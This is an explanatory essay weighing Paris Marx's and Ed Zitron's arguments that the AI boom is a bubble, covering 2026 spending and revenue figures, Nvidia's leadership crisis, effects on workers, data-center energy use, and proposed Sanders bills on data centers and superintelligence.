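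At the end, Bateman asked what would change Zitron's mind. Zitron said companies would have to run language models for 0.0001 cents per query, or some similarly tiny amount. At that price, the roughly 2.5 billion messages ChatGPT handled each day in mid-2025 would cost $2,500 a day. OpenAI could make a profit at a cost thousands of times higher, so Zitron's test is much stricter than his own argument requires. A better test would be whether revenue covers the full cost of serving customers and developing the next model.

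### The figures for 2026

Spending has risen faster than almost anyone expected. Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026), from October, gives the year's plans for capital spending, meaning money for long-lived assets such as data centers and chips:

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 |
|---|---|
| Amazon | about $220 billion |
| Alphabet | up to $205 billion |
| Microsoft | about $170 billion |
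| Meta | up to $145 billion |
| Total | up to about $740 billion |

The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, so the plans are a rise of about 80% in one year. The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (2026) reports that the boom has pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, meaning that the cash their businesses generate no longer covers what they spend on building. Both can borrow easily, and negative free cash flow is not a loss. But Bateman's point that the giants could pay for the build-out themselves is weaker now than it was in 2025.

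Much of that money goes to Nvidia. On November 17, 2026, it reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, double that of a year earlier, and net income of $65.3 billion, according to Xinhua's *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026). Nobody disputes that companies are buying chips, but Nvidia's profits don't show whether the buyers will earn the money back.

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, Dina (2026) reported in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*. Its operating loss rose to $10.9 billion from $10.1 billion in the second quarter, according to Landymore (2026) in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*. That loss excludes $2.6 billion that OpenAI paid its staff in shares, the Chinese financial site JRJ (2026) noted in *OpenAI's quarterly revenue jumps nearly 50%*. Including those shares, OpenAI spent about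 $2.35 for every dollar of revenue.

These figures give both sides some support. Press reports put OpenAI's revenue at $4.3 billion for the first half of 2025, so its quarterly revenue has more than quadrupled since then. Its adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from about $1.50 to $1.09 in one quarter. But in that quarter revenue rose by about $3.3 billion while costs rose by about $4.1 billion. Zitron had told skeptical listeners to watch for this pattern of costs growing along with revenue. The costs include training future models, though, so they don't prove that OpenAI loses money on each answer.

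OpenAI's forecasts have also proved unreliable. In October it reported that revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, which Landymore notes was $20 billion less than it had told investors a month before.

### The case that there is no bubble

The journalist Derek Thompson summarized the opposing case in November in *Did Jensen Huang Just Pop the AI Bubble?* (Thompson, 2026). He compared the boom with the dot-com years, when investors paid several hundred times annual earnings for some companies. Nvidia's shares cost less than 13 times its earnings. He also quoted the economist Jason Furman, who chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers under Barack Obama. Furman calculated that the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, had risen about 135% since the end of 2019, while the companies' earnings had risen about 125%.

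These comparisons are less reassuring than they look. When one company buys $30 billion of chips from another, the seller counts the full amount as revenue at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. Total profits therefore rise during a building boom and fall when the building stops. A low price relative to earnings can also mean investors expect earnings to drop.

Thompson's other evidence is harder to dismiss. By the early 2000s, more than 95% of the fiber-optic cable that telephone companies had laid was idle. In 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip that first went on sale in 2022, had risen more than 50% since the previous December. If companies had built far more than anyone wanted to use, the rent on an old chip would be falling. Demand for computing power is strong at current prices. Zitron would answer that AI companies are paying with investors' money,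 and the H100's rent can't show how much demand would remain if users had to pay the full cost.

Thompson thought the opposite case wasn't hard to make either, citing rising borrowing costs, slower revenue growth at the leading AI companies, the success of politicians hostile to AI in the 2026 elections and the trouble at Nvidia. Economists were also divided. In the conversation *bubbel trubbel* (Krugman, 2026), Paul Krugman called himself "surprisingly uncertain", while Jared Bernstein said that AI was "probably a bubble" and might also transform productivity. Furman wasn't sure, but he estimated that the S&P 500 would most likely fall 25% if there was a bubble and it burst, according to *Former White House economic adviser warns* (National Business Daily, 2026).

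### Huang's resignation and the markets

Bernstein and Krugman recorded their conversation on November 12, the day Huang resigned. According to Reuters' *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns in blow to AI boom* (2026), he left after revelations of extramarital affairs, including one with a woman suspected of spying for China. By November 17, Nvidia had lost nearly 40% of its market value since October. Marx and Zitron recorded their second Nvidia discussion during this period, and the show's notes said Huang's "crimes" were threatening to burst the bubble.

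That claim went beyond the evidence. In *The NVIDIA Bubble*, Zitron (2026) cited press reports that companies linked to the woman had sent as much as $12 billion of restricted chips to China. He also cited Culper Research, an investment firm that bets on falling share prices, which alleged that at least 20% of Nvidia's sales in its 2026 financial year came through China. These were allegations, and President Trump, who supported Huang, said the government had no evidence that Huang had broken the law. If the allegations are true, Nvidia could lose sales and face penalties. But smuggling would suggest that buyers want the chips, so it would be odd evidence of a bubble.

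Zitron also wrote on November 17 that Huang was "not coming back", but Nvidia reinstated him six days later. Nolan (2026) reported in *Nvidia board votes unanimously to reinstate Jensen Huang* that days earlier the company's chair had said the board did not intend to bring him back. According to Orton (2026), in *Jensen Huang reinstated at Nvidia after unanimous vote*, Trump had called for Huang's return the day before the reinstatement, and wanted Nvidia to continue investigating its compliance with export controls.

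The episode showed how quickly AI shares can fall, and how much investors had staked on one company and one man. It didn't test the bubble argument, which is that customers can't afford what they have ordered. Nvidia reported its doubled revenue five days after Huang left. A more relevant item in the podcast's notes is a *Wall Street Journal* article in which Huang worried that Nvidia might not keep up with its own financial commitments.

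AI shares recovered some of their losses by December 1, when the S&P 500 closed at 7,404, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close higher as AI rally extends into December* (2026). Three days later the index fell 1.5% to 7,297. The Straits Times' *Wall Street records sharp drop as Nvidia sparks fresh AI worries* (2026) attributed the drop in AI shares to one report that Nvidia would probably file its quarterly accounts late and another that OpenAI was behind its own fourth-quarter revenue targets. Oracle, which has borrowed heavily to build data centers for OpenAI, fell to its lowest price in more than three years.

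Chip shares had already fallen the way Marx expected, but the wider market had not. Furman's 25% drop would take the S&P 500 from its December 4 close to about 5,500. The industry also had not received the relief that Marx thought it was waiting for in 2024. The American government was paying more than 5% to borrow for ten years, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks end mixed as rotation continues* (2026), and investors expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates again the following week.

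## Work, data centers and who pays for the boom

Marx worries less about investors, who chose to risk the money they will lose if the AI bubble bursts, than about people who had no such choice. He argues that generative AI harms these people whether or not it works as advertised, because employers, governments and cloud companies can gain from it either way. An employer can cut its wage bill with software that does a job badly, or blame the software for layoffs it wanted anyway. A government can let an automated system refuse people benefits. Cloud companies charge for computing power whether or not the results are useful.

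Marx's best-documented example is Australia's Robodebt scandal, which predates ChatGPT. He described it in *What's the problem with AI?*, a 2025 interview for Irish readers. An automated government system wrongly classified people as ineligible for benefits, and they then had to prove it wrong. By Marx's figures, the system harmed 443,000 people, some of whom took their own lives, and led to an A$1.8 billion settlement.

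The case shows how much damage a faulty system can do when the people it misjudges have to prove it wrong. It is weaker evidence that governments gain either way, since Australia ended up paying for the failure. Suppliers are in a safer position. In *The UK Government's AI Obsession Is a Big Risk*, Marx and the journalist Will Dunn discussed the British government's use of chatbots to write laws and its growing reliance on American technology. The companies that sell this technology earn money even if the laws turn out badly.

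### Jobs and art

Marx doesn't expect chatbots to take over most people's work. In *Chatbots Won't Take Many Jobs*, an episode of the podcast *Tech Won't Save Us*, he and the sociologist Aaron Benanav discussed why earlier waves of automation hype didn't lead to mass job loss, and how to keep AI from giving employers more power.

Marx returned to the subject in 2025 with Brian Merchant, whose book *Blood in the Machine* is a history of the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machines that threatened their livelihoods. Merchant argues that bosses use AI to "kill jobs and degrade work", in the words of the notes on Tech Won't Save Us. On this view, managers choose to lay people off, and the quality of the software is only one of the things they consider.

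By July 2026 Marx was putting more emphasis on AI as a pretext for layoffs. In *Bernie and AOC Are Taking On AI*, an article for The Nation, Marx (2026) wrote that in many cases bosses use AI as an excuse to lay people off and cut costs, "not because AI is really replacing those jobs". He added that businesses were cutting AI spending because they saw no return. Some may have been doing so, but OpenAI's revenue rose by nearly half in the quarter when he published the article.

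His earliest version of the argument concerned art. The 2023 essay "Generative AI closes off a better future" draws on a speech by the novelist Ursula K. Le Guin, who distinguished creating art from producing commodities and warned that the profit motive often conflicts with the aims of art. Marx argued that generative AI gives companies a new way to make cheap commodities. Earlier digital technology had helped employers break skilled jobs into simpler, worse-paid ones, and he expected AI to do the same while giving management more control over the stories a culture tells. When he discussed the essay on the podcast Ten Thousand Posts, he also argued that these tools limit what people can imagine and therefore what they can want.

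Marx wrote that ChatGPT could offer only "plagiarized mash-ups" of its training data. The mathematical results of 2026 make that claim hard to defend as a general limit on AI, but Marx's economic argument doesn't depend on it. Even if AI can only write duller scripts, a studio may accept them if they cost far less. The studio can most easily do without junior writers, who would otherwise have learned to write better scripts.

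### Whether AI is behind the layoffs

Companies' explanations for layoffs are a poor guide to whether Marx is right. A company with weak sales has a reason to cite AI, because shareholders may take it as a sign of progress. Another may replace people with software and not say so, to avoid bad publicity. Any count of layoffs that companies attribute to AI could therefore be too high or too low, and it would leave out freelancers, such as commercial artists, who stop getting commissions.

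Layoff counts also miss people who were never hired. Researchers can look for them by comparing employment in a field with its earlier trend, but this assumes the trend would have continued. It might not have, because companies hired heavily during the pandemic boom and interest rates then rose fast. Marx himself explained the tech layoffs of 2022 this way. Few companies could have reorganized their work around ChatGPT within months of its release, so AI is unlikely to have started any hiring slump that began in early 2023, though it may have deepened one. A better test would compare hiring in occupations where AI can do much of the work with hiring in similar occupations where it can't, before and after the tools spread.

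Marx's "in many cases" is a reasonable guess about motives, but his article offers no evidence of how many cases there are.

### The objection from Blix and Glimmer

Some of Marx's allies on the left think critics should talk less about hype. In *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us*, Blix and Glimmer (2025) accept that the industry constantly exaggerates. But they argue that calling something hype is a technical claim that a tool can't do what its sellers promise, and that employers and governments would still use AI for the same purposes if the exaggeration stopped.

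Blix and Glimmer's main example is wages. When an executive announces that AI will soon do some job, the announcement serves as an advertisement to investors and corporate customers and a threat to the people who do the job. Those workers become easier to replace, or at least believe they are, so they have less power to bargain. Blix and Glimmer compare the likely result to fast fashion and IKEA furniture, which took over large markets by being much cheaper, though somewhat worse. They imagine one licensed therapist supervising ten chat windows, or junior programmers with a few weeks' training in writing prompts earning unskilled wages.

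AI can replace people even when its work is much worse than theirs. Suppose an employee's work is worth $100 to a company and costs $50 in wages, which leaves $50. A chatbot's version is worth only $60 but costs $5, which leaves $55, so the company earns more by switching. The employee can compete only by accepting $45 or less, so wages may fall even if the company never buys the chatbot.

The claims that AI doesn't work and that it replaces workers can both be true if "doesn't work" means that AI does a job worse than a person would, or worse than advertised. They conflict if "doesn't work" means that the output is worthless, because a company that replaced its staff with worthless software would soon have to hire people again, unless it had never needed them.

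The example is also in tension with the bubble argument. Ed Zitron holds that AI companies charge much less than their services cost. If the chatbot's price rose from $5 to $15, it would leave the company only $45, and the employee, who leaves it $50, would be the better choice again. So if Zitron is right, some of the pressure on wages comes from investors' subsidies and should ease after a crash. Marx can hold both views, but then part of the harm he describes is temporary. Better models would add to the pressure by making replacement more attractive, which would strengthen Marx's case about work but weaken his case about AI's limits.

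Marx had already said much of what Blix and Glimmer want critics to say. In late 2023, he told *Disconnect* readers to fear AI rollouts that affect workers and citizens, not computers that enslave people. But he treats the threat of job loss differently. According to the subtitle of a related piece linked from Disconnect's *Bernie Sanders has AI policy all wrong*, tech executives use that threat "to distract from how AI is really used against workers". For Blix and Glimmer, the threat is itself one way employers use AI against workers. They have the better argument here, because a threat can hold down wages even if no one carries it out.

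Blix and Glimmer also have a better example than Robodebt of a government that benefits from errors. The State Department's "Catch and Revoke" program uses AI to scan social media and cancel the visas of foreigners whose speech conflicts with American foreign policy. Blix and Glimmer argue that mistakes help officials who want to frighten people into silence, because nobody can be sure of being safe.

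### Data Vampires and *Hyperscale*

Marx covered the physical side of the boom in 2024 with *Data Vampires*, a four-part series of his podcast about hyperscale data centers, the communities around them and the future Silicon Valley wants to build. He replayed it in September 2026, before the book came out. Marx (2026) re-released the first episode in *Data Vampires Redux*. In it, he interviewed the cloud consultant Dwayne Monroe and the economist Cecilia Rikap. He also drew on an interview with Mike Rogoway, a journalist at *The Oregonian*, about tech companies and water rights. The last episode is called "Fighting for Control".

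*Hyperscale* grew out of the series. Its central claim, according to the book's website, is that the greatest threat from AI is "a global environmental disaster already in the making". In Goodman's *Regulation Should Target AI’s Current Harms, Not Superintelligence Possibilities* (2026), the Democracy Now! interview about the book, Marx said that tech companies wanted to be seen as climate leaders in 2019 and 2020, then dropped their targets to pursue generative AI. Some companies that could not connect to the local electricity grid have built gas plants on site. New gas plants usually run for decades, so they may keep producing emissions after the boom ends.

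In his article for The Nation, Marx says data centers also harm the people who live near them, through rising power bills, high-voltage cables across private land, damage to water supplies and the constant hum of cooling equipment. He cites polls in which more than 70% of Americans oppose data centers near their communities. In the Irish interview he also raised the use of minerals in servers, which wear out faster than home computers because they run all the time. Operators say they recycle some parts but don't say what share.

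More efficient models may do little to limit electricity use. Marx notes that Nvidia and Microsoft themselves expect demand to rise as AI becomes more efficient. If each answer took half as much electricity but people asked for three times as many, total use would go up by half.

Marx's interviewer told him that Ireland's 82 data centers use about 20% of the country's energy. That figure is about right for electricity but too high for energy as a whole. Ireland's Central Statistics Office found that data centers used 22% of metered electricity in 2024, up from 5% in 2015. Electricity is only around a fifth of the energy Ireland uses, once fuel for transport and heating is included, so data centers use closer to 5% of the total.

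The Irish share had already reached 18% in 2022, and ChatGPT appeared only at the end of that year, so generative AI can't explain most of the growth. This weakens Ireland as an example of what chatbots do to a power grid. It is less of a problem for *Hyperscale*, which also covers cloud storage and cryptocurrency.

The effect on household bills depends on local rules. When a data center needs new power lines, the utility may spread the cost over all its customers or charge it to the data center. If the data center closes early, which is more likely if the bubble bursts, the remaining customers may have to pay for lines that nobody needs. Electricity prices also rise for other reasons, such as the cost of gas, so a higher bill near a data center doesn't by itself show that the data center caused it. Caruso (2026), in *The data center panic is built on distortions, myths, and lies*, an opinion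 piece in the *Washington Examiner*, dismisses the opposition as not based on any evidence. That is too sweeping given the Irish figures, which come from a government statistics office.

Data centers also provide jobs, though many will end when construction does. These jobs help explain why opposition to data centers can divide the left. Phillips, who wants unions and regulators to confront AI together, warns against treating blue-collar workers as class traitors.

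Reviewers have mostly praised the book while noting that it takes a side. Kirkus, an American trade reviewer, called it "vigorously researched" and "tech and advocacy journalism". The *Financial Times*, which longlisted it for its 2026 business book award, described it as "polemical". The *Daily Mail*, a conservative British newspaper, found it "passionate" and "well-argued", which fits Marx's observation that opposition to data centers crosses party lines. These quotations come from the book's publicity, which favors praise.

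### What Marx wants done

Marx supports a moratorium on new data centers. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one in December 2025 and introduced a bill with Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez in March 2026. The bill would stop construction until strong national safeguards were in place, including rules to keep companies from releasing harmful products, according to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, a statement from Sanders's office.

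But Marx thinks Sanders has accepted the industry's own account of AI. He criticizes a nine-minute video in which Sanders interviewed the chatbot Claude about privacy and democracy and got answers that agreed with what his questions implied. He also criticizes Sanders's statement that AI will almost certainly be the most transformational technology in history. Sanders proposes a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies so that the public can share the wealth. Marx doubts that generative AI is the economic revolution this plan assumes. He prefers Ocasio-Cortez's attention to people whom AI has already harmed, such as victims of deepfakes (fake images or videos of real people).

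The contrast is less clear than Marx makes it. In the statement on the moratorium, Ocasio-Cortez herself spoke of the "existential harm AI poses to our society", though she may not have meant extinction. Blix and Glimmer's argument about wages also gives Sanders a good reason to worry about workers even if AI is mediocre. Apart from the moratorium, Marx's article calls for evidence-based policy but doesn't propose specific rules for chatbots.

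The disagreement sharpened in September 2026, when Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a second bill. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, it would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced AI development until a federal regulator had set safety rules, and direct the government to seek international agreements. In his October interview, Marx again treated fear of such systems as a distraction. If superintelligence never arrives, the permanent ban would not require companies to change what they do now.

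The pause is different because it would apply to work already under way. Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* also defines superintelligence broadly enough to include a system that merely matches human abilities "across a broad range of domains or tasks". Such a law could restrain companies long before anything like science fiction appeared. It would also weaken their case for building more data centers, many of which they build to train more advanced models. Marx could reject Sanders's reasons for the bill and still want much of what it would do.
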